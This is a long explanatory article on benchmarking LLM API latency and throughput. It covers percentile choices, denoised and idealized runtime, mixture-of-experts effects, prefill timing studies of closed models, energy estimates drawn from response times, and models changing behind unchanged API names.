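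Artificial Analysis counts a failed request as a speed of zero when the endpoint is at fault, as with server errors, timeouts and rate limits. Without this rule, an overloaded provider could improve its score by rejecting requests. But a few failures hardly change the result, because the company takes the median within each run. If three out of ten requests fail, the median still falls among the seven that succeeded. If six fail, the median is zero, and that run lowers a 20-run average by about 5%. The company publishes the error rate separately, which is more useful for judging reliability.

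The test program runs in a single Google Cloud region, us-central1 in Iowa, which gives providers with machines nearby an advantage. The company acknowledges this and is considering adding more locations to reduce it. The advantage is small for long answers and larger for time to first token.

A provider that knows when it is being tested could give the tester better service. Artificial Analysis's terms forbid providers from identifying its traffic and treating it differently, whether by sending it to reserved hardware, putting it in smaller batches or serving it a different quantization of the model. Artificial Analysis checks by sending identical requests from its main account and from independent accounts set up like an ordinary developer's. If the results differ materially, it investigates, and it may remove the provider from its rankings or publicise the breach.

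This check should catch a provider that favours the company's known account. It is less likely to catch one that recognises the test prompts, because the independent accounts send the same prompts and would get the same special treatment. Drawing each run's prompts from a large set makes them harder to recognise. The terms also require providers to confirm their quantization on request, but for a closed model the company cannot verify the answer.

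A fast endpoint may also be less accurate. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 endpoints for six open-weight models with copies the company ran itself, and 24 scored significantly lower. Providers had quantized weights, rewritten low-level code or capped the length of answers, and some had shipped bugs. Testers must run their own copy of the model to make this comparison, so outsiders can't repeat it for a closed model.

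### MLPerf Endpoints

MLPerf Endpoints, run by the non-profit industry body MLCommons, publishes the hardware along with the speed. Earlier MLPerf inference tests ran the model server and the program that sent the requests on one system. MLCommons explains that the new test program sends requests over a network to any address where a model is available. It opens its connections in advance, so the time needed to set them up does not inflate the results.

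The submitter runs the test at many levels of concurrency (the number of requests in progress at once). Each run records total throughput, speed per user and time to first token. The published chart shows how much speed per user falls as the system serves more users. It does not draw a smooth line between the measured points, because performance can collapse suddenly between two levels of load. Each point links to a description of the hardware and software, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*.

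The first demonstration round, in March 2026, had entries from AMD, Google, Intel, Krai and Nvidia. The models included DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 Coder 480B. In July, the cloud company CoreWeave submitted an entry that ran DeepSeek-R1 on 68 Nvidia GPUs. It produced 441,740 tokens per second across 16,384 concurrent requests, or about 27 tokens per second for each request. Nvidia's entries for version 1.0, in November, used Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

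All of these models are open-weight. The test program could also measure closed models, since it needs only an address, and MLCommons says it wants to cover commercial APIs. The obstacle is probably that a company submitting a closed model would have to describe the machines that run it.

The results still help in interpreting closed models, because they show how little a customer can learn about a system from the speed it delivers. Nvidia compares two systems running Kimi K3. The newer one, with 32 Vera Rubin chips, handled 1,024 requests at once and gave each user an average of 50.4 tokens per second. The older one, with 48 GB300 chips, handled 48 requests and gave each user 56.2. Customers would have seen similar speeds, yet the newer system produced 19 times as many tokens in total. The first-token times differed more, with nine in ten requests getting their first token within 4.7 seconds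 on the newer system and 2.3 on the older, but an outsider might have attributed that difference to the network or a queue. MLCommons had not yet verified the Vera Rubin results when Nvidia published them.

Speed per request can also be calculated in different ways. Dividing the newer system's total of 41,414 tokens per second by its 1,024 requests gives 40 per request, but Nvidia reports 50.4. Nvidia presumably calculated a speed for each request and averaged them, which can give a higher figure than dividing the total by the number of requests. CoreWeave's 27 tokens per second comes from simple division, so it is not directly comparable with Nvidia's 50.4, and the two figures are also for different models.

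### Typical, slowest and fastest replies

Suppose a tester sends the same request 20 times. Eighteen replies take between 2.0 and 2.4 seconds, one takes 9 seconds and one takes 60.

| Summary | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Median | About 2.2 seconds | A typical request |
| Mean | About 5.4 seconds | Total waiting time, divided by the number of requests |
| 95th percentile | 9 seconds | The limit that 19 out of 20 requests met |
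| Minimum | 2.0 seconds | The least delay that the tester observed |

The median shows how long a user typically waits for a reply, and it would stay the same even if the slowest reply took an hour. Someone who has to process a million items one after another needs the mean, because the rare slow replies add to the total time. In this example, two replies account for nearly two thirds of that total.

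High percentiles matter most when a task depends on many calls. If 5% of calls are slow and an agent makes 50 in a row, the chance of at least one slow call is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This assumes slow calls occur independently, but they probably cluster at busy times, which would leave more tasks with no slow calls and others with several. Estimating high percentiles also requires many requests. With 20 requests, the 95th percentile depends on the second-slowest reply, and a useful 99th percentile requires at least several hundred.

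Testers report different percentiles. For time to first token, MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* results site charted the 99th percentile in June 2026, CoreWeave gave the 95th in July and Nvidia gave the 90th in November. Nexithon Technologies prefers goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every time limit the customer has set. For example, the first token might have to arrive within 0.5 seconds and each later one within 0.05. Goodput is directly useful to a buyer, but it depends on the limits, so two goodput figures are comparable only if the limits were the same.

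The minimum response time is the most informative measure of the provider's system, though a poor guide to what customers will experience. Queues and network delays can only add time, so they affected the fastest of many identical requests the least. The tester has to keep the length of the answer fixed and prevent cache hits, or the minimum may come from a short reply or a stored prompt. The minimum also falls as the number of requests grows, so a model timed 1,000 times has an advantage over one timed 20 times. If the provider is busy around the clock, even the fastest reply includes some delay from other customers' requests. Estimates of denoised runtime, the time a provider's own system would take without delays from load, start from these fastest replies.

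## Can the unknown hardware be factored out?

The fastest of many identical replies contains little delay from other customers, but its speed still depends on the provider's chips and software. Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues (2023) developed a method for removing the effects of both in *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs*. They tested ten models in September and October 2022. HELM, Stanford's broad test of language models, includes both the fastest reply time and the time with the effects of chips and software removed (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022).

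Denoised runtime removes only the delays caused by load. Idealized runtime also removes the effects of the provider's hardware and software by estimating how fast the same model would answer on one specified setup.

### Estimating denoised runtime

The procedure needs only an API:

1. Send synthetic prompts of fixed sizes (such as 1, 512, 1,024 and 1,536 tokens) and request outputs of fixed lengths, from 1 to 64 tokens.
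2. Repeat each combination several times and keep only the fastest time.
3. For each prompt size, fit a straight line to the fastest times as the output gets longer.
4. Read off two numbers. The line's height at one output token is the prefill time, and its slope is the number of seconds per further token.

These numbers give the time for any other prompt and output length in the tested range. On four HELM tasks, this method cost almost 50 times less than sending every question to the API 50 times.

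A straight line fits because each token needs about the same amount of arithmetic. For a prompt of p tokens, the model performs about

24 · p · h² · l · (1 + p/6h)

operations, where l is the number of layers and h is the width of the model's internal vectors. OpenAI's davinci, the GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. That makes about 348 billion operations per token, or two per weight. The p/6h term comes from attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others. It adds less than 3% for a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the most davinci could take, so Narayanan and colleagues left it out. Short prompts don't keep the chips fully busy, so the prefill estimate uses several straight segments instead of one line.

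### How good the estimates are

The lines fitted the API times well, with R² (the share of variation a line accounts for) ranging from 0.917 to 0.997 across six models. If the denoised estimate is a lower bound, raw response times should be longer than it, and they were in 96.6% of cases. But this is a weak test, because an estimate of zero seconds would have passed in every case.

The method deals well with occasional delays. Even with J1-Large, one of the steadier models from AI21 Labs, some replies took up to three times as long as others. Response times for the larger J1-Grande varied so much that it often took longer than J1-Jumbo, which has ten times as many weights. The denoised figures restore the expected order, at about 2.3 seconds for Grande and 4.4 for Jumbo with 512 prompt tokens and 100 output tokens.

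Constant delays are harder to remove. When Narayanan and colleagues sent up to 32 requests in parallel to v4-s3, an early Anthropic model, response times rose by up to a factor of two. Each measurement was the fastest of ten trials, so taking the minimum did not remove the effect of the load.

The prefill estimates are less reliable than the time per token. OpenAI's API appeared to prefill 1,024 tokens in 0.033 seconds, less than the 0.045 seconds for 512. At 348 billion operations per token, even eight Nvidia A100 GPUs running at their theoretical peak would need about 0.14 seconds for 1,024 tokens. OpenAI may have used more or faster chips, or reused stored results from an earlier trial. The fitted line may also be slightly off, and an error that is small relative to a two-second total is large relative to a prefill time of 0.03 seconds. Uncertainty in the prefill time matters a great deal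 for a classifier that returns one token, though hardly at all for a 100-token answer.

Denoised runtime also reflects the provider's software. In one multiple-choice experiment in HELM, it was 0.075 seconds for BLOOM and 0.71 seconds for OPT. Both are open-weight models with about 175 billion weights, and both ran on eight A100s, so neither size nor chips can explain the ninefold gap.

### Putting the models on the same chips

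To compare the models themselves, Narayanan and colleagues built copies of them on A100s, using Nvidia's Megatron software. They needed to know only each model's architecture, such as the number of layers and their width. They filled the copies with random numbers instead of the trained weights, since multiplying by either takes the same time. They then timed the copies in the same way as the APIs, but with no other users on the machine.

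Their figures for davinci and v4-s3 show how much this can change a comparison. The table gives the time for a 512-token prompt and a 100-token answer. Each sum starts with the prefill time, then adds the time per token for each of the 99 tokens after the first.

| | OpenAI davinci | Anthropic v4-s3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 175 billion | 52 billion |
| Through the API (denoised) | 0.045 + 99 × 0.030 ≈ 3.0 s | 0.193 + 99 × 0.057 ≈ 5.8 s |
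| On the common set-up (idealized) | 0.178 + 99 × 0.081 ≈ 8.2 s | 0.108 + 99 × 0.054 ≈ 5.5 s |
| Chips in the common set-up | 8 | 4 |
| Chip-seconds on the common set-up | 66 | 22 |

Through the APIs, davinci was almost twice as fast as v4-s3. When both ran on the common set-up, davinci took 50% longer, so its speed advantage through the API came from OpenAI's system, not the model.

Even the common set-up favours davinci, because it had eight chips and v4-s3 had four. Measured in chip-seconds (time multiplied by the number of chips), davinci used three times as much hardware time as v4-s3, which is close to the ratio of their sizes, 3.4. Multiplying chip-seconds by a rental price or by a chip's power draw gives an idealized cost or energy use. Nobody outside the companies can do this for the API times, because they don't know how many chips were used.

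The choice of speed measure also affects which models seem to combine speed and accuracy best. Narayanan and colleagues plotted accuracy against speed for four tasks, including film reviews and college chemistry questions. When they used raw response time, davinci was on the Pareto frontier for every task, meaning that no other model was both faster and more accurate. It was off the frontier for all four when they used idealized runtime instead. HELM, which compared 30 models, found no strong overall trade-off between accuracy and denoised runtime. Much of the variation in denoised runtime came from the length of each task's prompts and answers.

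### When the real service beats the ideal one

Narayanan and colleagues expected the three times to follow a fixed order:

raw ≥ denoised ≥ idealized

The first step holds because noise can only add time. The second holds only if the common set-up is at least as fast as the provider's. The idealized time was longer than the denoised time in 64.2% of cases for OpenAI's models, 15.7% for AI21 Labs' models, and zero for all other providers' models.

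The name "idealized" is misleading because it means standardised, not fastest possible. A longer published version of the study, *Cheaply Estimating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer Models*, lists possible reasons for OpenAI's lead: better hardware, more efficient software, caching, or a model compressed by a method such as quantization. If OpenAI had compressed davinci, the copy on the A100s would have been a slightly different model.

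Better software alone could explain why OpenAI's API took less time per token than the Megatron set-up. At two bytes per weight, davinci takes up 350 billion bytes. Eight A100s can together read about 16 trillion bytes a second, so they need at least 0.022 seconds to read the weights for each token. OpenAI's API took 0.030 seconds per token and the Megatron set-up took 0.081. OpenAI could therefore have reached its speed on the same eight chips, while the Megatron set-up ran at about a quarter of the speed its memory allowed.

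Some providers' services were always slower than the common set-up, and in a number of cases much slower. Narayanan and colleagues concluded that their assumptions about these providers' hardware and software were fairly accurate. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows only that the common set-up was faster.

### Models with a secret architecture

Calculating idealized runtime requires knowing a model's architecture, which rules out most of today's leading closed models. Narayanan and colleagues left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 for this reason. HELM reported denoised runtimes for every model but idealized runtimes only for those with a public architecture. Shah and Chava could have estimated a denoised runtime for ChatGPT in 2023, but could not have converted it to a runtime on their own GPU.

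HELM measured efficiency, but its successor, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), covers only capabilities and does not measure speed.

Researchers who estimate energy use still need something like idealized runtime. *Breaking the ICE* (2025) uses it directly to estimate energy and carbon emissions. For closed models, other researchers have replaced the missing information with assumptions or a local substitute.

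*How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) relies on assumptions about the unknown hardware. It puts GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a class of models with more than 70 billion weights and assigns eight GPUs to each, and four to each of the "mini" versions of OpenAI's models. It also assumes that providers process eight requests at a time, and divides the power use among them. If the real number were 16, with the same response time and power draw, each request would use half as much energy as the paper estimates. Nvidia's newer system for Kimi K3 handled over a thousand requests at once, so the right number may be much larger than eight for some services.

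Jegham and colleagues also tried to identify chips from speed. GPT-4o mini generated tokens 60% more slowly than GPT-4o on OpenAI's API, and 27% more slowly on Microsoft's Azure. They inferred that OpenAI ran the smaller model on older A100s and Azure ran it on H100s. A statistical test seemed to support this, but it compared energy estimates they had calculated from the measured speeds and the assumed chips. The test could show that the two services differed in speed, but not why, since larger batches at OpenAI would also slow each customer's reply.

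In *The Real Cost of Context*, Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026) use a local substitute to estimate an API's energy use. They ran an open-weight Mistral model on three GPU configurations, with batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 requests, and measured time and power use. For each combination of configuration and batch size, they fitted one formula for time and another for energy. They then fitted a time formula to the API's response times and looked for the local combination that behaved most similarly, which they call a workload equivalent. They used its energy formula to produce the estimate for the API.

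This method needs no access to the provider's machines. Krupp and colleagues improved on the 2023 procedure by starting every prompt with a random number, so that the server could not reuse a stored prefill, and by testing prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens, for which the attention term is no longer negligible. In a model as wide as davinci, p/6h would be about 2.7 at 200,000 tokens, so attention would take more arithmetic than everything else. Krupp and colleagues therefore added a term for the square of the prompt length. They also added a term that allows each output token to take longer after a long prompt.

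Similar timing doesn't mean similar hardware or energy use. Nvidia's two Kimi K3 systems gave users similar speeds, although one produced far more tokens in total. An outsider could match either system to the same local set-up and get nearly the same energy estimate for both. *Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* (2026) also objects to using time as a proxy for energy, because the relation may not hold when providers use their hardware differently. *Towards Sustainable NLP* (2025) concludes that API providers should report energy figures themselves.

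A tester could also infer the missing architecture. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates a model's width, depth and size, partly from timing. If the estimates were accurate enough, the tester could build the copy needed for idealized runtime.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Narayanan and colleagues tested dense models, which use all their weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into blocks of weights called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The Mistral model that Krupp and colleagues used applies only 6 billion of its 119 billion weights to each token. Many leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, also have this design.

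The published version of the 2023 study notes that mixture-of-experts models require a slight change to the formula. That is reasonable if the model handles one request at a time, as the study assumes, because each token then activates the same number of experts. It is not enough for a busy server, where different requests in a batch activate different experts and the chips have to load all of them. In the models that *XShare* (2026) examines, a batch of 32 tokens activated 62% of all experts and a batch of 64 activated 95%.

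The time per token rises with the number of active experts. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) explains that, for moderate batches, loading the experts takes longer than calculating with them. *BASE* (2026) tested the relation directly by fixing how many experts a batch of 16 could use in each layer. In three model designs, the time per token rose almost linearly with that limit, with R² of at least 0.9967. A tester who knows how many experts are active can therefore predict the speed very well. An API customer doesn't know this number, because it depends on what other customers are asking at that moment.

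Idealized runtime consequently depends on the batch size that the tester chooses. Take a mixture-of-experts model with 119 billion weights, 6 billion of them active, and a dense model with 30 billion. For a single request, the first model has to read only a fifth as many weights per token as the second. In a large batch that activates 95% of its weights, it has to read almost four times as many. If reading weights were the only thing that took time, the ranking would reverse without any change in the models or the chips. (The comparison ignores attention, which *The qs Inequality* (2026) describes as largely the same for both designs.)

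### Modern serving systems

A tester who controls the machine can still predict many runtimes from a few measurements. *Latency Prediction for LLM Inference on NPU Systems* (2026) did this for four specialised AI chips from Amazon and Google whose inner workings are not public. On these chips, runtime does not rise smoothly with length, because the software groups lengths into "buckets". Two timings per bucket were enough to predict the rest, with a mean error of 2.15% over 248 cases. A secret chip design is therefore not a serious obstacle in itself, but testers of closed models also don't control the load or the software.

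The 2023 method assumes a constant time per output token. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them, can also break this assumption. The time per token is then the duration of one checking pass divided by the number of tokens it yields, and both can vary. In the mixture-of-experts model tested in *The Limits of Speculation* (2026), a typical pass took 8.98 milliseconds with one drafted token and 13.35 with nine. The longer drafts activated more than twice as many experts. Synthetic prompts may also give a different speed from real ones if their answers are easier or harder for the small model to guess.

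Speculative decoding also makes random weights less reliable for estimating runtime. A copy of the model with random weights would reject nearly all the drafted tokens, so it would run more slowly than the real model. In a mixture-of-experts model, random weights may also spread tokens across the experts differently from trained ones. A realistic idealized runtime for such systems requires both the trained weights and the architecture, and outsiders have neither for a closed model.

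## What can timing reveal about an undisclosed model?

To calculate idealized runtime, a tester has to know a model's architecture, which the developers of most leading closed models keep secret. Some researchers have instead tried to infer a model's design, size or energy use from its response times. The most convincing attempt so far is based on how the wait grows as the prompt gets longer.

### Why long prompts are informative

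In 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, timed two closed models from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. A difference in prices prompted the study. OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate per token at any length. Prices don't have to reflect costs, so the institute measured whether response times differed too.

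It recorded the time to first token for prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. Network and queueing delays can make up much of that time for a short prompt, but they hardly matter for a very long one because prefill takes many seconds. In the fit for Sonnet 5, about half a second of the wait does not depend on prompt length. That is a quarter of the total at 100,000 tokens but only 4% at 850,000.

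Most of the work in prefill is the same for every token, so it grows in proportion to the prompt. Full attention is the exception, because the model relates each token to every token before it. A prompt of 100,000 tokens contains about 5 billion such pairs, and one of 850,000 contains about 361 billion. The longer prompt has 8.5 times as many tokens but needs 72 times as much attention work. The wait should therefore follow a quadratic curve:

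T = α + βx + γx²

x is the prompt length in millions of tokens, and α is the fixed delay. βx covers work that grows in proportion to prompt length, and γx² covers full attention.

Developers can make γ smaller with sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent ones, or with linear attention, which replaces comparisons between tokens with a running summary of the text. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, which cuts the quadratic term to a quarter. A closed model's γ might show whether its developer has made a similar choice.

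### Keeping noise out of the measurements

Full attention may add only a few seconds to the wait, and a queue can easily add as much. Epoch AI therefore began all the prompts for a given model with the same text of about 2,050 tokens, which the provider already held in its cache. Each prompt then had a new random number, so the provider had to process the rest from scratch. With this shared opening, Sonnet's times varied much less. At 250,000 tokens, their median distance from the middle value fell from 0.35 seconds to 0.11. Epoch AI suspects that the requests all went to the same data centre or machine because they shared a cache, but could not confirm it.

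The requests went out one at a time, in blocks. Each block contained one request at every prompt length, in random order, and the fit gave each block its own baseline. A temporary slowdown in the service would therefore shift the whole block without changing the shape of the curve. The models had reasoning switched off and only had to answer "OK", so the wait did not include hidden reasoning.

Epoch AI then fitted the curve in three ways that treat delay differently. The main fit gives less weight to unusually fast or slow times. The second assumes that every request had some extra delay, and the third assumes that only some did. If a few delayed requests had caused the curvature, the three fits should have given different estimates of it. For Terra, the main estimate of γ was 8.0, and the other two fits gave 95% intervals of 6.7 to 8.6 and 6.3 to 8.9.

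### Similar waits from different curves

The main fits for Terra and Sonnet 5, in seconds, are:

GPT-5.6 Terra: T = 0.65 + 5.54x + 8.03x²

Claude Sonnet 5: T = 0.47 + 13.12x − 0.21x²

| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at 100,000 tokens | 0.65 + 0.55 + 0.08 ≈ 1.3 s | 0.47 + 1.31 − 0.00 ≈ 1.8 s |
| Wait at 850,000 tokens | 0.65 + 4.71 + 5.80 ≈ 11.2 s | 0.47 + 11.15 − 0.15 ≈ 11.5 s |
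| Cost of 10,000 more tokens, at 100,000 | 0.07 s | 0.13 s |
| Cost of 10,000 more tokens, at 850,000 | 0.19 s | 0.13 s |

A tester who timed the two models only at 850,000 tokens would have found almost the same wait for both. But in the fits, the quadratic term accounts for more than half of Terra's wait at that length and almost none of Sonnet's.

Fitting straight lines to the times would also have hidden the difference, because the best-fitting lines have nearly the same slope, 12.6 seconds per million tokens for Terra and 12.9 for Sonnet. Terra's line predicts a wait of −0.28 seconds for an empty prompt, which is impossible and shows that a straight line fits Terra's times poorly.

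Sonnet's γ may not be exactly zero. Its 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 1.3, and a γ of 1.3 would add 0.9 seconds at 850,000 tokens, compared with 5.8 seconds for Terra.

The Opus 5 result is inconclusive. The model's times were much noisier, and the interval for γ runs from −6.3 to 9.7, which is consistent with both a straight line and a curve like Terra's. When Epoch AI left out the block baselines, the estimate changed from slightly positive to slightly negative. The study's main text nevertheless describes Opus as close to linear and draws its conclusion about Anthropic's designs from both models, although nearly all the evidence comes from Sonnet.

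Epoch AI later found similar upward curves for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol. With GPT-6.1 Sol, γ fell from 11.7 to 4.8. The wait at 850,000 tokens dropped from 17.4 seconds to 15.1, but at 50,000 tokens it rose from 1.3 seconds to 2.3. Someone who tested only short prompts would have concluded that OpenAI had made the model slower. The times do not show whether OpenAI changed the model, the servers or both.

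### Other explanations for the shape

The design makes several other explanations unlikely. A gradual change in load would have affected long and short prompts alike, and a few slow replies would not have produced the same curvature in all three fits. Cached text can't explain the result either, since the providers reported the expected number of cached tokens for every request.

The study can't exclude delays that depend on prompt length. Anthropic might spread long prompts over more chips, which would reduce the curvature caused by full attention. OpenAI might send long prompts to busier machines, which would add curvature that attention didn't cause. Either effect would appear in every block and in all three fits. Epoch AI timed OpenAI's models at 250,000 and 275,000 tokens, on either side of the price threshold. But it fitted one smooth curve across all the lengths, so a change of machines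 at the threshold would have altered γ.

The measurements also cover little time. At the pace Epoch AI describes, each model's requests would have taken roughly 2 to 8 minutes if sent without a break, and the curves might look different at a busier hour.

These objections weaken the inference about architecture more than they weaken the measurement. In these tests, Terra's wait clearly grew faster than prompt length, while Sonnet's did not. The simplest explanation is that Sonnet relies less on full attention than Terra does. This also fits Anthropic's flat pricing and the direction many open-weight developers have taken, but only Anthropic can confirm it.

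### Estimating a model's size

The algorithm in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* estimates a model's width, depth (the number of layers) and total number of weights from timing and from the probabilities that some APIs return with each output token. The researchers tested it on 32 open-weight models with 135 million to 30 billion weights, so they could compare every estimate with the true value.

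The average error for width was 23%. Given the correct width, estimates of depth and total size were off by about 50% on average for models with at least 3 billion weights, and often by more than 100% for smaller ones. When the researchers used the estimated width instead, the average error in total size was about 65% for models with 4 to 30 billion weights. With an error of 50%, a model with 100 billion weights could be estimated at 50 or 150 billion. Estimates that rough would separate a small model from a very large one, but they are far too imprecise for building the copy that idealized runtime requires.

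Such estimates are also expensive. The width estimate typically used about 400 billion tokens per model. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, that would cost more than $3 million.

The timing estimate uses reference models of known size and assumes that moving from one type of chip to another multiplies all the times by a common factor. The researchers tested this by transferring results between Nvidia's H200 and A100 GPUs, and the average error stayed at about 50%. This is encouraging, but they ran one request at a time on machines they controlled and had not tried the timing estimates in varied serving environments. On a public service, load alone can make a larger model answer faster than a smaller one, as Bian and colleagues saw with Llama-3.1-405B and Llama-3.1-70B.

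The method infers depth from the quadratic growth in prefill time, so it works best when every layer uses full attention. The Qwen3.5 models, which use linear attention in many layers, did not fit the common formula and needed their own. Sonnet 5 would be harder, because its prefill time shows little or no quadratic growth. A tester would first need to know which kind of attention a closed model uses, and developers can keep that secret too.

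### From response time to energy

Energy is power multiplied by time, so response time can be used to estimate energy, and this works well on a machine the tester controls. *Towards Sustainable NLP* ran Mistral-7B on a single A6000 GPU and found a correlation of 0.996 between response time and energy per query. According to the paper, the relation is much less certain for an API, because network delay, other customers' requests and batching also affect response time. The paper suggests averaging many runs but notes that this does not remove the network delay, which is never negative and so can't average out to zero.

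Batching is the bigger problem when estimating energy from response time. Suppose a server with eight GPUs draws 7 kilowatts and takes 6 seconds to write a 300-token reply, using about 11.7 watt-hours (Wh). If it answers 8 requests at once, each accounts for 1.5 Wh, but if it answers 64, each accounts for 0.18 Wh, even though the customer waits 6 seconds in both cases.

Heavier load can even increase the time a request takes while reducing the energy it uses. *Late but Valuable* (2026) reports a test in which heavier load on one server doubled the time per output token, from 28 milliseconds to 56. A formula that assigns each request a fixed power would therefore double its energy estimate. But larger batches usually reduce the energy per request, as *Towards Sustainable NLP* found on the GPU it tested.

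Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026), in *This Is Taking Too Long*, tried to support such estimates with local measurements. They compared two small Mistral models on the company's API with the open-weight versions on six Nvidia GPUs, and concluded that the time per token can indicate the type of chip. Dividing their total times by the number of tokens gives these figures:

| Model | Mistral's API | H100 and H200 GPUs | A100 GPUs |
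|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo | 6.6–7.3 ms | 6.1–7.1 ms | 11.0–12.2 ms |
| Mistral-7B | 6.5–6.6 ms | 4.8–5.6 ms | 8.1–8.8 ms |

Mistral-NeMo's times resemble those of the newer GPUs, but Mistral-7B's fall between the two groups. The local GPUs processed eight prompts at once, but nobody outside Mistral knows the batch size on its servers. Krupp and colleagues acknowledge they can't make evidence-based statements about the actual hardware, which undercuts their conclusion about chip types.

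Later in 2026, Krupp and colleagues replaced the time per token with formulas for the whole response time. Among 15 local set-ups, the best match for Mistral's API was two H200 GPUs handling one request at a time. For a 2,000-token answer to a 200,000-token prompt, the formulas predict about 33 seconds for the API and 35 for the local set-up. The match is much worse for a 10,000-token prompt, where they predict 14 seconds for the API and 9 for the local set-up.

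Even at 200,000 tokens, where the two systems match closely overall, they differ in both phases. The API's formula gives a longer prefill but faster decoding, at 9.2 milliseconds per output token compared with 11.1 on the local machine. With the 10,000-token prompt, the local machine decodes faster, at 4.3 milliseconds per token compared with 6.8. The two systems evidently respond differently to long prompts, even though they run nominally the same model.

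The energy formula for the matched machine gives 0.45 Wh for a 500-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt and 5.9 Wh for the same answer to a 200,000-token prompt. The thirteenfold increase is probably more reliable than either figure, and it shows why energy estimates based only on output length fail for long prompts. Both figures assume that each customer has two H200s to themselves for the whole request, but a provider can reach the same speed while sharing its chips among many customers. Krupp and colleagues therefore present their result as an estimate based on the local machine's power.

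### Comparison with developers' own figures

OpenAI and Google have each published an energy figure for their chat products. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) compares these figures with outside estimates, including Jegham and colleagues' estimate based on API speed.

| Source | What the figure covers | Energy |
|---|---|---|
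| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh |
| Google | Typical request to the Gemini app | 0.24 Wh |
| Jegham and colleagues | GPT-4o, 300 output tokens | 0.42 Wh |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Open-weight models with over 200 billion weights, about 300 output tokens | 0.31 Wh (middle half of estimates: 0.16–0.60) |

The estimate from API speed is only 24% above Altman's figure, but this agreement is weak evidence for the method. Altman gave no query length, hardware or mix of models, and did not make clear whether OpenAI measured the figure or estimated it. If Jegham and colleagues had assumed that 16 requests, not eight, shared the hardware, their estimate would have been 0.21 Wh, which would also have looked reasonable beside the developers' figures. Google's figure has a firmer basis because the company measured it across its own machines, but Google did not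 give the length of a typical request either.

Oviedo and colleagues estimate energy from the total output of a fully loaded server, which an API customer can't observe. They find that estimates are 4 to 20 times too high when they ignore the batching used in real services. For Llama 3.1 70B, a test without batching gave 1.01 Wh per query, while a measurement under production conditions gave 0.05 Wh, after adjustments for numerical precision. All the researchers work for Microsoft, which has an interest in low figures, but independent measurements also show a large effect from batching. If the same effect applies to Mistral's API, the estimates based on one request at a time could be several times too high.

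### Why shape is easier to infer than size

Hardware affects a curve's height more than its shape. If a provider moved a model to chips twice as fast, β and γ would both fall by about half, and the curve would bend at the same prompt length. One measure of that length is β/γ, where the quadratic part of the wait equals the linear part. For Terra, it is about 690,000 tokens.

In the Mistral measurements, the serving system changes where the curve bends by a factor of more than two. The two parts are equal at about 67,000 tokens on Mistral's API and at about 28,000 on the two H200s, though both curves clearly bend upward. Terra's curve bends at about ten times as many tokens as the one for Mistral's API. Terra may therefore restrict full attention, as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models do with sliding windows, or it may do much more work per token in the rest of the model.

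Timing can support a claim that one model's wait grows faster with prompt length than another's, but claims about size, chips or energy need more information. At 850,000 tokens, Sol's fitted wait is 18.0 seconds and Terra's is 11.2 seconds. A tester can conclude from this that Sol is the larger model only by assuming that OpenAI runs both on equally fast hardware with similar batches. Identifying the chips requires assumptions about the model's size and how many chips share the work. Estimating energy use requires the power draw of those chips and the number of customers using them at that moment.

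## Is the model behind a name always the same one?

A tester who repeats a measurement a month later using the same model name may not reach the same model. The provider may have put a new version under that name, introduced a server fault, started running the model at lower numerical precision, or routed some requests to another model. If the provider has retired the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

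### New versions under old names

In June 2023, OpenAI moved the name "gpt-4" to a new snapshot. The March snapshot stayed available under its dated name, so outsiders could compare the two. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become much worse.

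However, all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied the same month with a test of composite numbers. (Arvind Narayanan is not the Narayanan who developed idealized runtime.) The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, not its ability, since neither version could reliably tell primes from composites.

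Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to their test. The March version of GPT-4 scored 84% and the June version 51%, about what guessing would give. The March version was therefore doing more than repeating one answer, at least with their prompt. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when the prompt asked for it. Another prompt might have restored the score, so the revised test doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. But users who kept their old prompt got worse answers from a model with the same name.

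A tester can avoid this problem by requesting a dated snapshot, provided that the company serves the snapshot in the same way every time.

### Faults and changed settings

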